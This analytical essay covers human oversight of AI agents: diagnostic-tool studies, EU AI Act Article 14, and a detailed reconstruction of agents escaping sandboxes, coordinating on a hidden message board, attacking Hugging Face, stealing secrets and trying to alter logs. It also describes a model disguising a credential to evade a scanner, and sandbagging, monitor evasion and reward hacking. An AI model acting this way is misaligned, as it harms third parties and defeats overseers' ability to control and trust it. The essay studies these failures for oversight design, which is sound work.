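In DiLLS, a developer can click from a stalled action in the table to the log entries behind it. The tool fills the upper layers by prompting the model to assess its own progress and explain why it changed its plan, and then summarising the operations.

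Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 developers on runs by Magentic-One, the five-agent team whose long runs also appear in the research on failure attribution. They chose four GAIA questions that the team had answered wrongly. Each developer spent 20 minutes diagnosing the failure on one question with DiLLS, and 20 minutes on another with the same interface reduced to a chronological log.

The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures each with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. They were also more confident with DiLLS (4.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42) and found the work less demanding. DiLLS helped most with finding poor plans and skipped actions. Developers can see these only by comparing what the agents planned with what they did, which required constant scrolling in the log.

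One developer noticed that the agents had found an article's web address again after changing their plan and had recorded this as progress, though they still hadn't extracted the information they needed. She opened the details and concluded that the agents were judging their progress without taking earlier plans fully into account. The summary's claim of progress was misleading, and the link to the lower layers helped her find out why.

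It's less clear whether the developers diagnosed the failures correctly. Sheng and colleagues had no agreed list of true failures to check the reports against, so the extra reports could include false alarms. In the earlier example of the wrong profit margin, a developer who traced the error to the search agent would report one failure, while a developer who also blamed the calculation and writing agents would report three, even though the calculation agent divided correctly.

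The developers agreed with one another more often when they used DiLLS. With it, 58% of the reported failures were found by all three people who examined the case, compared with 20% with the log. That is some evidence that the failures were real, since several careful people should notice a real fault. But all three also saw the same labels, and a red "failed" beside an action would attract everyone's attention even if the agents later recovered.

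The developers had to cite evidence for each failure, which should have removed some careless guesses, but they didn't test their proposed repairs. They also had up to 20 minutes of instruction and practice with DiLLS beforehand. A stronger test would use runs in which experts had already labelled the decisive mistake. Automated methods still fail to locate that mistake in most long runs.

### Why the two sets of results differ

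A better display helped the developers find more failures but didn't help Magentic-UI's users catch more wrong answers. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams measured different things.

| | New Magentic-UI display | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees with experience of using agents | Developers of multi-agent systems |
| Question | Is this answer right? | Why is this answer wrong? |
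| Runs | Half right, half wrong | All wrong |
| Comparison | A display that already had summaries and screenshots | A chronological log |
| Main result | Correct verdicts | Number of failures reported |

Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether anything was wrong, while the developers using DiLLS already knew that something was. The developers therefore had a reason to keep looking and no chance to approve a bad run. DiLLS also had more room to help, because its users would otherwise have had only a log. So it's quite possible that a layered summary helps people explain a known failure but does little to help them notice an unknown one.

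Confidence was the only outcome both teams measured, and it rose in both studies. In the Magentic-UI study it rose most among people who were wrong, so the higher confidence of the developers in Sheng and colleagues' study is poor evidence that their diagnoses were better. Sheng and colleagues could test this by mixing successful runs with failed ones and asking developers to tell them apart.

For now, developers have good reason to use a tool like DiLLS after a failure, but less reason to rely on it when deciding whether to approve a run. Customers and officials usually face the approval decision, which matters more when the system's output affects someone's job or health.

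### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An assistant that orders pizza isn't one of them, but a similar agent that screens job applicants could be. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text of the law, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

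- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment postponing it took effect on 27 July 2026. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before the rules apply, its provider can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly.

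There is a good case that summaries can satisfy Article 14. The article's standard is "appropriate and proportionate" abilities, and it doesn't require anyone to read a complete trace. It refers to interface tools and tools for interpreting output, which could include a list of requirements or a layered view of a run. Access to the full record also doesn't guarantee good oversight. Magentic-UI's users had all the steps and screenshots in the original display and still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, so a rule that made people read more might slow them down without helping them catch more errors. A summary that highlights an agent's assumptions could help an overseer interpret the result, and an overseer who understands the system's general limits doesn't need to catch every error.

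The argument against starts from the word "effectively". An overseer who approves nearly half of the wrong answers does little to prevent harm, even with a working stop button, because the overseer has to know when to press it. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Knowing about automation bias may not help much either. One participant in the Magentic-UI study admitted they could "shut [their] brain off" with such systems, and another doubted the agent's source but accepted the answer. If a summary makes people more confident in their mistakes, it undermines the awareness the law is meant to support.

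*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal article, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause overreliance. A provider can remove a misleading green tick, but it has little influence over an employer who gives each overseer hundreds of decisions to review a day.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them missed 46% of wrong matches, as Magentic-UI's users did with wrong answers, and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about 21%. If they relied on the same misleading summary, they could both miss close to 46%.

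A summary can probably satisfy Article 14, but to show that it does, a provider would need to test it with overseers like those who will use it. Describing its contents or showing that users like it would not be enough. The test would give overseers a mix of right and wrong outputs, under the workload they will actually have, and measure how many errors they miss and how confident they are when they miss them. The article sets no maximum for either measure, so regulators and standards bodies will have to decide how many missed errors are compatible with effective oversight.

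## The alarms before and during the Hugging Face incident

Overseers also have to respond to alarms from systems that are still running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had received several alarms in the weeks before the break-in. The company described these alarms that August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

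The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could measure the agents' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR (2026). Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

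| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who received it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff | Let the evaluation continue |
| 4 and 5 July | Outage of the package service, then an alert | Incident responders | Rebuild the service; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
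| 8 to 13 July | None reported | Nobody | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual requests involving identity and access | Security staff | Stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's findings | Both companies | Treat the two investigations as one incident |

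### Warnings in May and June

Agents began leaving requests for one another in the package service on 12 May, during training. By the end of the month, an internal team had seen an agent using this message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, the leaders who ran the response in July didn't know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

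The alert of 27 June came from a cybersecurity tool that watches network traffic. It was a structural signal, since it showed that a machine was trying many connections in turn but not why. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.

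The tool worked and the diagnosis was correct, so the failure was one of judgement. Each agent in ExploitGym had its own target, and neither the package service nor the internal network was one. The decision is still partly understandable, because agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, and a scan that would be shocking elsewhere may look like part of the test. The responders also didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. The agents kept those rights for more than a week.

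Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the later attack. The research model had trained while agents could use the board and reach the internet, so its agents could have tried the same things in the next evaluation. Stopping it would mainly have given people time to ask why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

### The outage and the restart

On 4 July the agents produced so much traffic that the package service failed. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and built a new copy, which started without the old message board. OpenAI also told the service's developer about the weakness.

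These were sensible repairs to a damaged service, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new copy came online. Sixteen hours later, they had a new message board to replace the way of communicating that the responders had removed.

An alarm about a compromised service can mean that one agent found a weakness by chance or that many agents are looking for weaknesses so that they can work together. Repairing the service is enough only in the first case. In Ashby's terms, the alarm gave one value to two disturbances that needed different responses. The observation from May and the diagnosis from June would have helped the July leaders tell which case they had. As in the travel run, where three reviewers could each approve one transcript, several groups each had part of the information and nobody combined it.

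The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that the company "knew in late May". One team knew, but the people who could have acted on the information apparently did not. This hardly excuses the company, because supervision includes passing such information on. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary from the same day says they "should have". "Should" is the better word for the June alert, because the responders already had the essential facts.

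### Eight days without an alarm

The attack on Hugging Face itself set off no alarm at OpenAI. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to return confidential information. By the next day, the agents had gone from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. This escalation took them under 13 hours.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chain of thought. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but hadn't switched them on for these evaluations. So the signal was missing in this period, while in May, June and early July people had a signal and misjudged it or didn't pass it on. Press accounts tend to stress one problem or the other. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was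 inadequate, which fits the days of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stresses the failure to act on warnings, which fits the weeks before it. The two problems need different remedies, because more monitoring would not have helped staff who had already read an accurate diagnosis and decided to carry on.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, to ask whether its own data was safe.

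The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just over eight days after the first leak. It flagged unusual identity and access requests in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents had attacked again. OpenAI says this activity wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face's investigators traced it back to OpenAI.

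Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with such credentials might be able to tamper with later alerts. OpenAI doesn't report any interference with the tool, and it says the attempts it observed to alter records of the agents' actions didn't affect the logs its monitors read.

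On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in at the company, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection by sharing it. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

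Even then, stopping the model took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving this family of research models, but they found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now building a tool to stop evaluations by type of agent, task or workload.

Outsiders learned of all this only when the two companies chose to tell them, much as California's regulator had depended on Cruise. EU law requires companies to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that way. Nolan (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after a Reuters report in September, although unnamed employees said they had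 known for weeks.

### A flat rate and rising severity

After the incident, OpenAI used monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of earlier runs. The review showed that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

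OpenAI charts these trends and uses a magnified scale for the serious cases. The following invented figures show how both can be true.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Minor unauthorised communication | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Serious unauthorised communication | 10 | 500 |
| Overall rate | 1.00% | 1.05% |
| Serious rate | 0.001% | 0.05% |

Serious cases have multiplied by 50, but the overall rate has risen by only a twentieth. In general, if serious cases begin as a share *s* of the total and grow *k* times while minor cases stay level, the total grows by a factor of

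1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

Here *s* is 0.001 and *k* is 50, so the factor is 1.049. On a chart that starts at zero, the line would look flat.

Chance makes the change even harder to see in the total. Suppose a supervisor checks 10,000 runs at random at each stage. The expected number of cases rises from 100 in the early stage to about 105 in the late stage, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about 10 in either direction. The expected number of serious cases rises from 0.1 to 5. If the serious rate hadn't changed, the supervisor would find two or more serious cases in only about one sample in 200. The count of serious cases is therefore the better alarm in this example, even though small counts are usually noisier.

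Another possibility is to keep one number but give serious cases more weight. If each serious case counted as much as 100 minor ones, the total in the table would rise from 10,990 to 59,990. The result depends on the weights, though, and somebody has to decide in advance which messages are serious. This is difficult because serious cases can start with messages that seem harmless. The board that led to the attack began with almost exactly that kind of message, a note asking whether anyone had a missing file.

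OpenAI calculated these rates only afterwards, so nobody there saw the flat line in June. Its researchers had also tuned the monitors to recognise behaviour that they knew about by then. The charts therefore don't show that supervisors could have told minor from serious communication at the time, but they do show that a count of unauthorised messages, the obvious thing to put on a dashboard, would have given little warning.

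Other rates would have given better warning. The same review found that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and cheated more. Some of this counted as success in the training scores, so a rising score would have looked like progress. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

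### The tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, or 22%. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI examined the agents' message board, it found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from these 198.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, these would include 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%). An unsolved task was therefore 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, and this ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed. The average over all 898 tasks would be 11%, which is far from the rate for either group.

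OpenAI attributes the 93% figure to agents rarely giving up. Those with hard tasks kept working, tried riskier methods and had more time to discover the board. Agents also took part in the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, which supports this explanation. It seems right, but it may not account for the whole 93%. Agents that had finished their tasks had less reason to ask for help, so even a harmless board would probably be full of hard problems. The figure also doesn't show what share of the agents with unsolved tasks joined the board or the attack.

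Still, OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the incident without reading any transcripts. A task that every model fails may be very hard or broken, and an agent with a large budget can behave unexpectedly on either. The developers could have checked these tasks by hand, set shorter limits or monitored their runs more closely. Monitoring only the 198 unsolved tasks would have cut the number of tasks to supervise by 78% and covered nearly all of those on the board. It would have cut the reading by less than 78%, because runs on hard tasks tend to be longer.

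The evaluation's results would not have revealed the attack. Most of these agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking for days without raising their scores. OpenAI is now training models with graders that also assess how an agent worked and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

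### Wider monitoring and authority to pause

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitors check the available reasoning and the sequence of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

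OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026), which reported these procedures on 18 August, described the pause as immediate. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

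The pause rule could matter more than the additional monitoring. In June the staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would pause by default unless they had a reason to continue. They would pause unnecessarily more often but miss fewer attacks, which is reasonable when a pause loses some computing time and an attack can harm another company.

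However, the rule has a gap because it depends on someone judging whether an alert is false. The June alert was true, but someone who believed that the scanning was normal for a hacking test might call a similar alert false today and let the run continue. OpenAI is preparing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which should make that judgement less likely.

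The timeline of the attack shows roughly what an hour's delay would mean. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent placed a malicious file on Hugging Face. Three minutes later a server returned confidential information, and by 05:04 live credentials were on the message board. If a monitor had noticed the file immediately and the staff had taken the full hour to pause the agents, the agents would have stopped at 05:35. That would have been too late to prevent the first leak, but more than ten hours before an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

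### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents regained internet access about 76 hours before the first leak and rebuilt the message board about 60 hours before it. OpenAI doesn't specify which event would have triggered the page, but either was early enough to fit its claim.

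The claim is also believable because the agents' reasoning was so explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". Another described what it saw on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and refused to take part. A monitor that could read such sentences wouldn't need to be sophisticated to flag them. OpenAI also tested a separate system that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on some runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

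However, OpenAI tested its monitoring on an incident it had already studied in detail. It says it used hindsight to improve the monitors that reviewed these runs. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same runs is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI also does not report the number of false alarms. Across millions of runs, even a tiny false alarm rate produces many pages, and staff who received hundreds a day might have treated the important one as they treated the alert in June.

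A stronger test would run the monitor, as it was on 1 July, on all of OpenAI's agents for the following ten days and count every page. OpenAI could also give some of the alerts to staff who didn't know about the incident and see whether they stopped the runs.

The claim is probably true as a statement about this attack. It's less convincing as a claim that OpenAI would have prevented the attack, because a page has value only if somebody acts on it. Suppose that the monitor covers the right run 95% of the time, that it flags a real attack in 90% of those cases, that staff decide correctly on 80% of the flags and that the stop works 95% of the time. The chance that all four go well is

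0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.65.

These percentages are invented, but they show how a system could stop only 65% of attacks even though its monitor catches 90%. Improving the monitor from 90% to 99% would raise the share of attacks stopped to 71%, while improving the staff's decisions from 80% to 95% would raise it to 77%.

### Actions that look harmless one at a time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent, related incident involving a different model. The paper came out on 20 July, the day the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The model was internal and could work on its own for very long periods. For one task, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack. At the point where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on a public website,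 following the benchmark's rules.

Most safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking for permission before sensitive ones. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could pass a check on its own, but anyone who read the steps together would see an attempt to get around the scanner. The model said it was doing this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

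OpenAI suspended the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. If the sequence seems to be heading past a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

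That judgement is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and nothing happened. The case is minor only if severity means the damage done rather than the damage attempted. The replays are also a fairly weak test because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour, and OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate.

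By 20 July, OpenAI had been running this monitor for several weeks on internal use of the long-running model. It therefore had a way to judge whole sequences around the time its ExploitGym agents were attacking Hugging Face, but it hadn't applied the monitor to those agents.

A monitor that follows one agent at a time can still miss what a group of agents does together. During the attack, one agent stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. To judge that step, a monitor needs information showing that the permission came from another agent that had no right to give it. Staff have half an hour to evaluate an alert, much longer than the six-minute deadline, so a monitor would have had to pause the agent without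 waiting for them.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Chain-of-thought monitoring is limited because a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behavior. According to Fortune, OpenAI says it designs its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, has made this problem more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so undetected. When they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial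 decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning.

These results mostly come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and says the model breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

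The fall in flags would be more reassuring if the monitors could read both models equally well. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80. If Astra gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the same 80% catch rate, or 100 times with a 40% catch rate. Other OpenAI alignment tests point to better behaviour, so the first explanation may well be closer to the truth. But researchers can't establish that from the flags alone. They would need tests in which they know what the model did without relying on its reasoning.

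US Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that the new model was "even less auditable and more prone to deception" (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI's results support the claim that it is less auditable. They also show that the model is better at deceiving on request, but do not show that it is more likely to deceive unprompted. Blumenthal was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. Such restrictions matter more if the company's own monitors can read less.

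### The incident of 20 September

An incident tested the new procedures within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network's filters, reached a public chatbot and, after a few trials, sent it 18 questions. Most contained clues from the task, and the others asked for ways to get more access to the web.

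This time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This is better evidence that OpenAI's monitors work than the replay of the July attack was, because nobody had tuned them on this incident. But it is only one case, and attempts that no monitor catches may never become public.

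OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but the agent kept running. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone did so by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. People who expected the automatic stop to trigger for anything serious could take the fact that it hadn't as a sign that the run was acceptable.

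OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, so the 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts may not have applied. If it did, the staff took five times as long as it allowed. They were still faster than in July, when the delay after the alert was five and a half hours, but this problem was much simpler and involved a single agent.

In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI responded by blocking this kind of access in two independent places. It also paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It won't resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised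 this behaviour correctly.

The pause was a much broader response than anything OpenAI did in June, when agents had taken over an internal service and nobody stopped the evaluation. But the person who acknowledged the September alert needed only to stop a single run without waiting for the automatic system.

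## Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident with AI analysts

After OpenAI stopped the July runs, it had nearly complete records of what the agents had done, but there were far more of them than anyone could read. Three outside investigators used other AI agents to read the records, and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took part under contract to METR.

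### The size of the record

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. One of their two main sources was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, because agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some that nobody could classify.

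The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million, the set held 2.6 billion tokens, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 70 years of full-time work to finish it. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could have read the whole set in about seven minutes.

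Most of the AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model time.

### From transcripts to conclusions

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this finds agents that did what the searcher already knows about. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board's location. This second set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first, and included agents that had used the board for other purposes.

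The transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended, but not when the agent took each action. The AI analysts looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so most hidden times had a close neighbour.

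Next, the analysts traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. Messages were often hard to understand on their own. For example, the investigators first took one recurring term on the board for a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript in sections. For each section, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarised each in context. Matching the messages written with those read produced a database of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. That is more than the board contained, probably mainly because the model also counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

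Finally, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them. It explained each hit and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated hits and a random sample of the others, sometimes sent a subagent to read a full transcript, and wrote up its conclusions with the most striking examples. This resembles Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, except that the agents writing the later summaries could go back to the original text.

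The investigators themselves read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts. An AI analyst had usually chosen the excerpts, though the investigators also read some at random. They didn't have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, including the one on evading security checks.

### A check on 100 messages

To find out how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and asked an AI analyst to find each message's writer in the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, the analyst should find nearly all the writers.

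| Who searched | Transcripts | Messages | Writers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, second visit | About 285 | 15 about the attack, from a sample of 100 | 3 |
| OpenAI, more detailed search | About 285 | The same 15 | 6 |
| OpenAI, larger sample | About 285 | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
| METR, third visit | About 1,300 | 100 of all kinds | 99 |

The check on the second visit showed that the first set was missing most of the attack. It also showed that the AI analyst had missed three of the six writers that OpenAI could find. For the third visit, the investigators told the analyst to try other methods whenever a search failed.

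That time, it found the exact action behind 93 messages. By METR's count, it also identified the agent, but not the action, behind another six. METR's table lists seven such messages and one with no known writer, which makes 101 in all, so there is a small counting error somewhere, but it doesn't meaningfully change the result.

METR concludes that agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. The rest is missing because some transcripts end early and sandboxes sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity. Both figures are reasonable estimates, but they are subject to chance. With 99 of 100 writers found, the true share could be as low as about 95%. For the 93 exact matches, the range is about 86% to 97%.

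If the analyst wrongly matched a message to an action, the set would also look more complete than it was. But anyone with the transcripts can check a match by comparing the message with the action, which is far easier than checking a conclusion about what hundreds of agents wanted.

High coverage doesn't rule out a rare but important event. One per cent of 63,000 messages is 630, which would be enough for a few agents to plan something. The sample also came from only one board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package service. The agents exchanged some files elsewhere, but the investigators' scans suggest that other channels carried only a small share of the relevant communication.

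### Errors by the AI analysts

The investigators found serious faults in the AI analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another, comparing two sets of transcripts, reported several differences that it had made up. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and made many false claims, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

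The analysts also wrote too much. They produced well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the main findings. Reading a thousand pages at two minutes each would take 33 hours, a large part of six working days. The investigators therefore faced a smaller version of the problem they were using the analysts to solve.

A subtler fault was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was, because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval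 came from other agents taking part in the attack.

The second analyst made the problem worse, since both seem to have been too sympathetic to the agent. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst had lied. They worry that the analysts' anecdotes make the agents look less deceptive or better coordinated than they were. A reader can't correct for both possible errors by assuming that the truth was worse than the report suggests.

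The investigators also had no real protection against an analyst that tried to mislead them. During the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of scope. Reading about agents that helped one another might also have made it more likely to protect those agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

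Two precautions could have reduced these risks. The investigators could have planted known misconduct in some of the transcripts and measured how much of it the analysts reported. They could also have repeated the most sensitive sweeps with another company's model, though METR's report doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed that. Both precautions could reveal ordinary blind spots, but they wouldn't reliably expose a deceptive analyst that recognised the test.

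METR replies that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and the amount of text supports this. That is a good reason to use AI analysts, but a weaker one for relying so heavily on one model from the company under investigation, or for limiting the on-site work to six days. METR also says that better prompts helped somewhat, but that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors.

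### Which findings are most reliable

The analysts' errors matter less for some findings than for others. The finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack is fairly robust to them. If 700 really did join, and the classifier missed 5% of them and wrongly counted 5% of the other 500, it would report 665 + 25 = 690, which is close to the true number.

The finding that agents very rarely considered telling a human about the misconduct is also fairly safe. The sweep for this behaviour produced ten hits, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Even if the sweep caught only a tenth of the real cases, there would have been at most about 60 in 1,300 transcripts, or less than 5%.

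It's much harder to establish that something never happened. The investigators found no agent that had managed to erase earlier parts of its own transcript, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. Even a single success would be important, and a sweep could easily miss it.

Some percentages depend heavily on definitions. One classifier flagged at least 20% of the agents as having shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. A supervisor who saw only one of these numbers could get a very different impression of the agents from a supervisor who saw only the other.

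Another reason claims about motives are uncertain is that the investigators couldn't test them on the main model. They concluded from what agents wrote in their reasoning and on the board that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, not to steal answers. An experiment could test this by giving new agents full information about the scoring and seeing whether they still attacked, but OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers.

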